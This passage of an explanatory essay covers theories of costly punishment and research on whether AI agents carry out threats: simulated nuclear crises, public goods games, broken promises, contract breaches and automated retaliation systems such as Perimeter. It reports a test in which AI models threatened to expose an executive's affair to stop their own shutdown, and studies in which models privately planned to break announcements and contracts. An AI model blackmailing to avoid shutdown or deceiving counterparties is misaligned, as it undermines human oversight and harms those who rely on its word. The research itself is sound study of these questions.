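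Biologists make the same objection to Frank using an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others with green beards. Mutants that had the beard but didn't help would take over. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, replies that an emotion causes both the behaviour and its outward sign. On this view, a mutation that removed someone's anger would also remove the angry face, so it could not produce a successful bluffer. This defence depends on how closely the emotion and its outward sign are linked. Reed and DeScioli's actress shows that people can fake the sign for a short video, though keeping up the act with people who know you well is probably much harder.

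Friedman and Singh's remedy relies on status within the group. Members of a small group soon learn who really takes revenge, but outsiders may know only the group's reputation. Each member would therefore like outsiders to fear the group while leaving others to take revenge and bear the losses. A group can discourage this by giving higher status, and with it better access to land or marriage partners, to members who are as vengeful as its norms require. *Negative Reciprocity* describes a similar model in which mild enforcement by the group, at little loss to the enforcers, is enough to sustain punishment that leaves the punisher worse off.

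### Rival explanations

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Robert Boyd and colleagues argue that competition between groups can favour punishers even if they do slightly worse than others in their own group. Cooperators give something up in every encounter, but punishing adds a further loss only when someone cheats. If a punisher loses 1 unit by punishing a cheat, and one encounter in a hundred involves a cheat, the average loss from punishing is only 0.01 units per encounter. A modest advantage for groups with many punishers can outweigh that loss, though it might not outweigh the larger loss from cooperating. This better explains how punishment persists once cheating is rare than how it began.

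Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that group selection may have played a part, but they doubt that people punish mainly to uphold norms that help the group. They cite an ultimatum experiment by Kagel and colleagues in which players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm that maximized the group's gain would give more chips to the player who valued them more, but people gave more to the player who valued them less. They also cite a study in which third parties' decisions to punish depended on whether the victim belonged to their group, but not on whether the offender did. If the purpose were to make offenders treat the group better in future, the offender's membership should have mattered too. The pattern looks more like a commitment to defend fellow members.

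*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert and colleagues, 2007) gives another explanation, in which people can opt out of a joint project and live on a small, safe income. When everyone in the project is a free rider, people earn more by leaving. Once most have left, small groups of cooperators can do well, and others return to join them. Free riders then exploit the cooperators, and the cycle begins again. But if punishers are among those who return, they can take over, and the population may stay cooperative for a long time. In Rand and Nowak's 2011 model, which also let free riders and people who had opted out punish cooperators, punishment no longer increased cooperation.

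Punishing may also benefit people by attracting partners. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (2016), Jillian Jordan and colleagues argue that punishing selfishness on someone else's behalf is less of a sacrifice for people who expect to gain by being trustworthy. In their experiments, people trusted such punishers more, and the punishers did return more of the money that others entrusted to them. When people could show their trustworthiness by helping, which is a clearer signal, they punished less, and punishing did less to earn others' trust.

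This explanation works better for punishment on behalf of others than for rejections in the ultimatum game. A proposer would rather deal with a responder who accepts low offers, so responders committed to rejecting them lose out when proposers can choose their partners. In the pie example, a responder's commitment helps the responder only if the proposer cannot easily find someone else.

Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*, trace punishment to a dislike of being worse off than others. In their model, this dislike spreads through a population that starts out purely selfish, and it accounts for the amount of punishment in three public goods experiments. But they measure fitness by earnings relative to the rest of the group, so paying to reduce someone else's earnings is less of a sacrifice. They also leave out the punishment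 of cooperators. A general dislike of inequality does not easily explain other evidence that Akdeniz and van Veelen collect. People reject fewer unequal offers when a computer makes them, and some reject offers even when only they lose money by it, which increases the inequality. If the disposition to punish evolved to influence people, it should depend on who chose the offer and what else they could have chosen.

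The behaviour all these theories try to explain may be rare in ordinary life. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues in *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012) that experiments show people will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means, but not that such punishment sustains cooperation outside the laboratory. In his reading of the anthropological evidence, small societies rely mostly on measures that put little burden on the punisher, such as gossip, ridicule and exclusion, or they share the burden of harsher ones. Friedman and Singh give an example from Nepal in which the punishers even benefit. Villagers "jail" a cow that grazes in the wrong place and keep its milk until the owner pays a fine.

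Guala's point weakens any theory on which people often accept large losses to punish others. It does less damage to the commitment theory, which predicts that people known to be disposed to punish will seldom have to do it. But that prediction also makes the theory hard to test in the field, because revenge could be rare either because everyone fears provoking it or because nobody is disposed to take it. Laboratory samples may also exaggerate the disposition. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that people from rich Western societies insisted on larger minimum offers than people in almost any of 15 small-scale societies.

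### Who gains from evolved commitment

A disposition can spread because it benefits the people who have it, whether or not it benefits anyone else. In the trust game, vengefulness makes both players better off by making trust safe. In the pie example, a detected commitment only moves 3 units from the proposer to the responder, and an undetected one destroys all 10. If proposers detect commitment half the time, committed responders average 2.5 units, compared with 2 for uncommitted responders, so commitment spreads. But proposers' average falls from 8 to 2.5, and the two players' combined average falls from 10 to 5.

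The same process can also favour unfair demands. Akdeniz and van Veelen find that if responders can commit to any minimum and proposers can always detect the commitment, selection favours ever higher demands. A responder committed to rejecting anything below 9 would get 9. They compare this with a mafia boss who kills subordinates for bringing too little money, or destroys businesses that refuse to pay for protection. A reputation for carrying out such threats brings the boss more money, just as a reputation for rejecting low offers helps someone who insists on an equal share. But extortion reduces total wealth and can move money from poorer people to much richer ones.

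Anger can also harm the person who feels it when circumstances differ from those in which it evolved. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that this happened to the low-earning punishers in Dreber and colleagues' repeated game. On their account, defecting in return would have been enough to deter others, but these players also had a taste for revenge that had evolved for single encounters. So we can't conclude that costly punishment is desirable, either for the punisher now or for anyone else, just because it evolved.

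## Do today's AI agents carry out their threats?

In the deterrence game that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran with people, second players carried out 43% of the threats that first players had defied. No equally direct figure seems to exist for AI agents. Most current agents run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and act by generating text, including commands to other software. Researchers have tested these models in simulated wars, in games with costly fines and under contracts. The closest test of follow-through is a series of simulated nuclear crises in which models announced what they would do and then chose their moves in private.

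### Signals and actions in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totaling 329 turns, in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly signaled a move and chose an actual one, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. All-out conventional war scored 100 and a limited nuclear strike 450. An action counted as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points.

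| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |

A model fails to follow through when its action falls short of its signal. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of the three models, but when it deviated, it usually did less than it had signaled. When Claude deviated, it usually did more. Of Claude's actions that scored between 200 and 500, 70% went further than the signal, while 84% of its actions below 200 matched it. Payne sees this as a strategy of earning trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later. But part of the pattern may come from grouping actions by score, because any group of unusually aggressive actions will include many that went beyond the signal.

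These rates measure follow-through only loosely. A model that announced artillery exchanges and then launched an all-out conventional war still counted as following through, since those options are only 40 points apart. Opponents also saw each signal only after the turn ended, so it could not deter them on that turn.

The table's figures may also include accidents, in which the simulation replaced a model's nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. In at least one example, Payne lists the accidental result as the model's action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, and models went further than their signals roughly 105 times. If the table includes accidents, they could explain a good part of that excess, but not the cases where models did less than they had signaled.

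In 64% of its games, Claude made the most extreme threat, a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities, but it never carried one out. On one such turn, it wrote that the threat showed resolve "without actually using strategic weapons". It isn't clear how many of these threats opponents defied, since some games ended soon afterwards.

### Explicit threats and what followed them

Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. The rate was similar for Claude (29%) and GPT-5.2 (27%), but GPT-5.2 made 241 threats, nearly one for every turn it played, while Claude made 34.

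The 27% figure understates how often threats worked if some were meant only to stop the opponent from going further. Those threats succeeded when the opponent held steady, but Payne counts that as a failure. Payne also gives no figure for how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened, so the threats might have made no difference. And Payne doesn't count how often models carried out threats that opponents defied, which is the figure needed for a comparison with the 43% for people.

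In the nine games with no stated deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened constantly but acted with restraint and rarely carried out its threats. In one game, it warned Claude that it would respond if Claude took more territory or used nuclear weapons. On the same turn, Claude made a limited nuclear strike, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering using its own nuclear weapons.

Opponents could easily notice this pattern because each turn the simulation showed every model its opponent's last five signals and actions, with the mismatches marked. In another game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that GPT-5.2 was undermining its own threats by repeatedly de-escalating, and Claude pressed its advantage. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Each threat it failed to carry out made the next one less believable, the reverse of how the chain store builds its reputation.

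The models' ratings of one another fit this account less well. In open-ended games, opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 43% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude, which is surprisingly high for a known bluffer. Payne explains that opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back, as it usually did. On this reading, a reputation for consistency protects an agent only if it has consistently punished.

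### How a deadline changed GPT-5.2

The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which both sides knew. If neither side had won outright by then, the one with more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games against other models. It used nuclear weapons in every deadline game, compared with 17% of its open-ended games.

In one of these games, against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it signalled a series of nuclear strikes and chose to carry them out, and an accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. In its reasoning, Gemini had dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff. It had learnt from the unfulfilled threats, but that lesson no longer applied near the deadline. GPT-5.2's new willingness to carry out its threats didn't deter Gemini either, because Gemini didn't believe in it until too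 late.

A model that threatened only to protect its reputation would back down more often near the end of the game, like the chain store in its last towns. GPT-5.2 instead became more aggressive, because escalation directly helped a player win. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Escalation also wore down both sides' forces, but a player who was behind on the last turn had no reason to save them. In a contest over mineral rights, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike on the final turn by noting that "there is no future turn to recover".

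Carrying out a threat was therefore often profitable in this simulation, which made the threat a warning in Schelling's sense. The purchasing agent, by contrast, must give up a profitable contract to carry out its threat. Payne's results are thus better evidence of whether models do what they announce than of whether they will punish at a loss.

The deadline may not have been the only cause of the change, because the deadline scenarios also described greater dangers, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government. Payne suggests that OpenAI's training gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this.

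### Did credibility make escalation faster?

Payne concludes that conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible, because a leader who believes an opponent will strike may try to get ahead by escalating first. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played against itself. In one of them, two copies of Claude rated each other as credible, reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and finished the game on turn 7.

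The other two games suggest the opposite. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but in 40 turns they never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear options soonest, on turn 1. Each model played only one game against itself, and Claude and GPT-5.2 played different scenarios, so the differences could have many causes.

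Even a believable threat deters only if backing down looks better to the target than going on, and the scenarios made backing down look disastrous. In one, the model learnt that its allies would abandon it if it seemed weak. In another, it learnt that survival required "decisive nuclear action". This may be why no model chose any of the eight concession options in any of the 21 games. A negotiating agent with less alarming instructions might concede more often.

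The small number of games makes these findings tentative, and the developers of all three models have since released newer ones. A later test suggests that the setting matters a great deal. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 76 crises. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. No model chose a strike more than 1.9% of the time, whereas 95% of Payne's games included one. The gap is very wide, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because a game contains many decisions.

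Each crisis in this benchmark was a single multiple-choice question, so the benchmark could not show whether a model would carry out a threat it had made. But Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An agent may therefore threaten something in one run and decide against it in the next, even if nothing has changed. Its threats are then as hard to believe as those of an agent that calculates that a punishment is no longer worthwhile. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when sentences about a danger to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike were added to the prompt.

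### Blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office. A model managed email at a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways of protecting itself, so the results don't show how often models would make such threats in normal use.

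These tests ended with the threat, so they do not show whether a model would have exposed the executive if he had ignored it, when exposing him might no longer have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported that its later models rarely or never blackmail the executive in this scenario. That is encouraging, although the scenario is now well known and models can sometimes recognize a test.

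### Whom language models punish

Public goods games let models punish other players at a loss to themselves. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) repeated the four-person game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. Its agents used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model in six sizes.

The table shows average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens. The last column shows how much the punishment an agent received changed with each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that more generous agents received more punishment.

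| Model size (billions of parameters) | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment slightly lowered contributions at every model size. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. Three of the six models mainly punished high contributors, a pattern called antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found among people in some cities. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more than high contributors.

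One reason for the difference is that punishment had less decline to prevent among the models. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round as cooperators gave up on free riders, while the models' contributions generally stayed level or rose.

The experiment's instructions may be another reason, since none of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions punishment. If the agents didn't know about punishment when they contributed, fear of it could not have influenced them, though they might still have reacted to losing tokens in earlier rounds.

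People's antisocial punishment is partly revenge, but Teo found almost no link between an agent being punished in one round and punishing others in the next. This is weaker evidence against revenge in agents than it seems, because the punishment prompt lists only the current round's contributions and omits any earlier punishment, so the agent may not have known it had been punished. The software also recorded unreadable answers as zero punishment, which would weaken any real link.

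Two of the three models that punished generosity, the 1.5 and 14 billion parameter versions, already did so in round 1, when there was no earlier round to retaliate for. The 7 billion parameter version started by punishing low contributors instead. Teo warns that the pattern also changed with the wording of the prompt. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" had no consistent effect on contributions.

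*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) asked agents to explain their choices in a similar game. It used four larger models from different developers and told each agent to maximize its own score. One agent punished a player who had contributed 10 tokens, slightly less than the others, because taking away three tokens for each one spent seemed "a worthwhile investment". Another decided that punishing wasn't worthwhile yet, but that it should show it was willing to punish later. A third held back to avoid starting a cycle of retaliation.

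In these explanations, punishment is an investment in future cooperation, whereas people often punish out of anger. An agent that punishes only as an investment has no reason to punish in the last round, or after a threat about a single encounter. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, and this model had been prompted to consider whether punishing was worthwhile.

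Punishment doesn't seem to have left the agents better off. In one set of games, agents contributed 48% of their tokens and earned an average of 184 each over ten rounds. The same contributions would have earned them about 258 without any punishment, and they would have earned 200 if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment therefore seems to have taken about 73 tokens from each agent, including both what they spent punishing others and what they lost when punished. Madmoun and Lahlou didn't run the same game without punishment, so it is unclear how much the agents would have contributed then.

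When agents could send a one-word message before contributing, contributions rose to 71% but average earnings fell to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. But the games they compare may have differed in length. In another version, where everyone who could send messages contributed everything, average earnings were 480 tokens. Each agent would have earned 800 tokens in ten such rounds and exactly 480 in six. If the games with messages were shorter, lower total earnings wouldn't show that the messages did harm.

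### Promises that models break

A model that drops a threat after it fails is abandoning an announcement that no longer benefits it, and models do the same with other announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six kinds of one-round game. They told each model what it had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. On average, models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of cases.

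If all announcements were equally common, a model whose announcements had no effect on its actions would break its word half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options, or about 67% of the time overall. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, which suggests that its announcements did not influence its actions. The lowest rate was 29.4%, for one of Alibaba's models, so announcements did influence some models.

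Models broke their word in 73% of cases when doing so benefited them without harming the group, but in only 38% when it also harmed the group. In most cases, their written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking a promise. This may be because they had not made the promises themselves. The experimenters chose what each model announced and told it to maximize its payout.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games, writing a private plan before each announcement. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the player who made the least effort, but it did 62% of the time in a game where someone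 had to volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 98.6%.

In the settings where models broke their word most often, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. They therefore meant to mislead from the start, unlike a threatener who intends to punish but later backs down. Breaking their word was not always selfish. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill equally, the Llama agents announced they would order expensive dishes but nearly always ordered cheap ones, which left everyone better off.

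Some models became more honest with experience. In the restaurant game, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 broke its word in at least 90% of cases throughout. When Shi and colleagues mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others ignored them, which created differences in earnings that lasted all ten rounds. A threat could cause a similar misunderstanding between two companies' agents if one intends to carry it out and the other assumes it won't.

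### Contracts that models violate

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the purchasing agent's situation. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each acted as either a supplier or a customer under a catering contract that no outside party enforced. Payments and deliveries alternated over 11 weeks. The other party was a computer program that either kept the contract as long as the model did or never performed its side.

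Models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games against the cooperative program. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate as a customer, usually because it withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived. The supplier could punish a violation only by withholding goods, so it had no way to punish one after the last delivery. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning found that about 94% of customers' violations were deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers' violations. Rising prices and lost deliveries sometimes kept suppliers from meeting their obligations.

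When the other party broke the contract first, models responded in kind in at least 89.5% of games. Doing so cost them nothing, because once a customer had stopped paying, a supplier could only lose money by continuing to deliver. Suppliers sometimes stopped too late. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit as a supplier to customers who never paid, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped at once and lost nothing. Neither result shows whether a model that had threatened to cancel a contract would do so while the contract was still profitable.

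When the models negotiated their own contracts, they added no clauses about what would happen if something went wrong unless their instructions encouraged it. They could have agreed, for example, to reduce the next payment after a short delivery or to end the contract after any violation. A purchasing agent that negotiated this way would have no agreed penalty for a late supplier and would have to rely on threats it made later.

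Instructions greatly affected how often the models broke contracts. The original prompts told the models only to maximize their earnings. When Sajja and Zimmermann told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned substantially less than a reference program that kept its contracts. A company can therefore make its agent more likely to keep its commitments, but it may have to give up some profit. It is not known whether an instruction to carry out threats would work as well, because the agent would have to harm the other side at a loss to itself.

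## What changes when a machine executes the punishment?

A company that wants suppliers to believe its purchasing agent's threats could let the language model negotiate and leave the punishment to a short, separate program. The program would check the delivery record at the agreed hour and cancel the contract if the goods hadn't arrived. Kavka and Quinn both imagined automatic devices of this kind, and software makes them easy to build.

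Such a program could commit the company more firmly than a manager could. Its rule stays the same until someone changes it, and a supplier could read the rule in advance, which isn't possible with a manager's intentions. The program also doesn't reconsider after the threat has failed. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) makes this point about nuclear weapons, arguing that a computer will launch no matter how irrational launching has become, unless its designers build the losses into its instructions. In the deterrence game, an automatic punisher removes the second player's option of accepting a grab.

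Simple programs have these advantages more than language models do. Nobody can reliably predict a large model's behavior by inspecting it, and in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark the same prompt often produced different answers. But simple programs can express only simple threats. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews ways future AI systems might bind themselves, and finds that simple automatic devices suit destructive threats but probably could not represent most complex trade agreements.

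### What the target has to verify

The supplier needs to know that the company is running the program it described, that the company will not change it, and that nobody can override it. Doubts about these points compound quickly. Suppose the first player in the deterrence game thinks there is an 80% chance the program is real and, if it is, a 70% chance nobody will override it. If the second player would otherwise accept a grab, the chance of punishment is 56%, just above the 53% needed for deterrence. A further 10% chance that the program fails to notice the grab lowers it to 50%, which is too low to deter the first player.

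Showing the supplier the code does not settle the first doubt, because the company could show one program and run another. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses several remedies. Cryptography can prove which program produced a result, although in 2023 this made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. A trusted intermediary could vouch for the program, but might take a bribe to lie, especially if no single participant could prove the deception. Another remedy is to penalize cheating afterwards, but this fails when the cheater gains more from one act than the penalty takes away.

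A smart contract, which is a program that many computers run together on a shared record, can make it hard for either side to change the rule later. But the contract still depends on outside information. If someone enters a false delivery time, the program will punish a supplier that delivered on time. Sun and colleagues point out that a commitment can be perfectly credible even when its inputs are wrong.

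Overrides are harder to rule out because the company can often undo what the program does. It could let the program cancel the contract, then sign an identical one the next morning. The program would bind the company more tightly if it held a deposit and gave it away if the company kept buying from a late supplier. Schelling's house buyer makes a similar commitment by betting with a third party. Leskelä adds that inspecting an agent cannot reveal everything it arranged beforehand. For example, the company might already have set up a subsidiary to buy the goods.

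Threats also have a weakness that cooperative agreements lack, because the target may refuse to check whether the commitment is real. Checking takes effort, which a trading partner will make because it wants the agreement to hold. Leskelä therefore expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, except for threats from devices so simple that the target understands them at a glance.

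### How people choose when they program an agent

People have to decide in advance what the program will do, and they may decide differently than they would in the moment. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) tested this in four online experiments. Some participants made their own choices during play, while others instructed a computer agent beforehand. In the first experiment, participants offered another player a share of 20 lottery tickets. In the next two, they received an offer of only 2 or 3 tickets. In the last, they sold mobile phones to a buyer who, unknown to them, followed a script and conceded almost nothing.

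| | Programmed an agent | Acted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 39% | 62% |
| The same, in a repeat experiment | 45% | 60% |
| Reached a deal with the tough buyer | 23% | 44% |
| Final demand, out of 760 points | 484 | 307 |

People who programmed agents were more generous and less willing to accept unfair treatment. De Melo and colleagues suggest that programming makes people consider every possible case and rely on general norms of fairness. In the repeat experiment, a third group stated their choices in advance without an agent and accepted 46% of the low offers, almost the same share as people who used agents. So the effect seems to come from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine.

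The acceptance rates combine results from the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, the proposer keeps their share whatever the responder does, so a rejection is a protest that hurts only the responder. People with agents rejected offers more often in both games.

The five comparisons of punishment that Brandts and Charness reviewed suggest the opposite, that people punish less when they decide in advance. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), a much larger experiment with over 8,000 participants, found that deciding in advance did not change how often people rejected unfair offers. It did lead them to reject fewer fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. Programming a punishment may therefore make it more accurate without making it harsher.

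In de Melo and colleagues' experiments, the other side never saw the program, so the participants' choices show how they wanted to respond to unfairness but not what they would threaten. The phone buyer followed a script, so sellers could not influence its behavior by being firm. Since a failed negotiation earned nothing, firmness mostly lost them deals.

Programming can also make people less aggressive. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* reports that people in its experiments cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving vehicle than when they drove, because immediate selfish rewards became less prominent. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, this happened even when people could reprogram the vehicle along the way. But the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that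 other studies have found more selfishness and cheating when people delegate.

Many people would also rather not give up control. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI that advised them and 19% preferred one that acted for them, even though the AI that acted for them produced the largest gains. A principal who feels this way will want to be able to override the agent, which makes the threat less believable.

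### Perimeter and the 1983 false alarm

The best-known automated punishment is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. By Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it worked in stages:

1. Someone first had to switch the system on.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then watched for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
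3. After detecting one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership.
4. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers in the bunker of the Soviet Perimeter system, who were to launch small rockets that would fly across the country and trigger the remaining missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) cautions that accounts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

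On these accounts, people still made the final decision. Perimeter made retaliation possible even if the leaders were unable to order it, but the officers in the bunker could still have seen no point in retaliating. The Soviet government also told outsiders little about the system, which limited its value as a deterrent. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because it was kept secret.

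A person can recognize a false alarm before anyone acts on it. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. If he had passed on the warning, Soviet leaders might have ordered a nuclear strike in response to an attack that had not happened. Petrov worked in early warning, not on Perimeter, which would have waited for an explosion. A machine that launched on a warning alone would have had neither a person to question the warning nor a requirement to wait for an explosion.

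Two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, nevertheless argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. As Field reports, they thought hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving leaders too little time to respond. They proposed an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would assess incoming missiles itself, without having to wait for one to explode.

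Horowitz, a political scientist, gave Field several objections. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusions too readily. In one study, pilots said they would not believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence, but in a simulator they believed one without any and wrongly remembered seeing some. A future Petrov might defer to the computer in the same way. Another objection is that developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, since there have been no real nuclear missile exchanges to learn from.

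Horowitz's main reply was that the United States doesn't need to respond so quickly, because it can be confident of retaliating even after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer that by then a first strike has already happened. That is true, but a faster response would prevent that strike only if the prospect of it deterred an attacker who would otherwise expect to escape retaliation. The case for automation therefore depends on how likely an attack is to disable the country's forces or leaders. In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues more generally that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they trust their ability to strike back.

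France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they won't hand key nuclear decisions to AI, according to Horowitz, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia has made no such pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the American and Chinese understanding as informal and propose a binding treaty against automated launch. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible. A state would have as much trouble proving that it had not automated its weapons as proving that it had.

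### Do automated nuclear threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how automating a threat affects the people it is meant to influence. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft against the invading force. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the arrangement.

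The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 and dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might allow an override. Each person in the first two studies read only one version. The third study, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), who read both. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

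| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% for both) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. Automation changed some people's minds, but between 42% and 47% still supported defying the threat, depending on the version.

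Puzzlingly, the MPs became more willing to back down even though they didn't think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, and so more inclined to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also be easier to justify to voters when the threat is unprecedented. No direct evidence supports either explanation. Since the MPs saw both versions, some may also have guessed that they were supposed to answer differently for each, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this design worked well.

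Automation did not significantly change how threatening the public found Russia, or their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected a stronger reaction to the automated threat, but opinions may already have been too extreme to move much. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compares the automated threat with a vague one that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one made people see Russia as more dangerous, favour more military spending and support disarmament less. Much of the reaction may therefore come from the explicit nuclear threat, regardless of whether a human or a machine controls the launch.

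Participants in all three studies were told that the system was real, but a state making such a threat would find that hard to prove. Schwartz and Horowitz note that no state is likely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage, states also have a reason to pretend they have automated. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that even a modest chance that the system exists might worry an opponent, but their experiments did not vary this chance. An unconfirmed claim could have a much smaller effect.

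### The arithmetic of error

The public's fear of accidents weakens the threat, because for it to work, a target must also expect to be spared if it complies. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike after defiance by about 12 points and the perceived chance of a mistaken strike despite compliance by about 13. If people meant both estimates literally, automation gave them no extra reason to comply. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still make a target back down, which would make sense if backing down led Russia to switch the system off.

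The deterrence game shows how much error a threat can tolerate. Let *e* be the chance of wrongful punishment, meaning punishment of someone who in fact complied. A first player who would get *a* by sharing now gets *a*(1 − *e*) on average. Grabbing is worth *b*(1 − *q*), as before, where *q* is the chance that punishment follows a grab. Deterrence therefore needs

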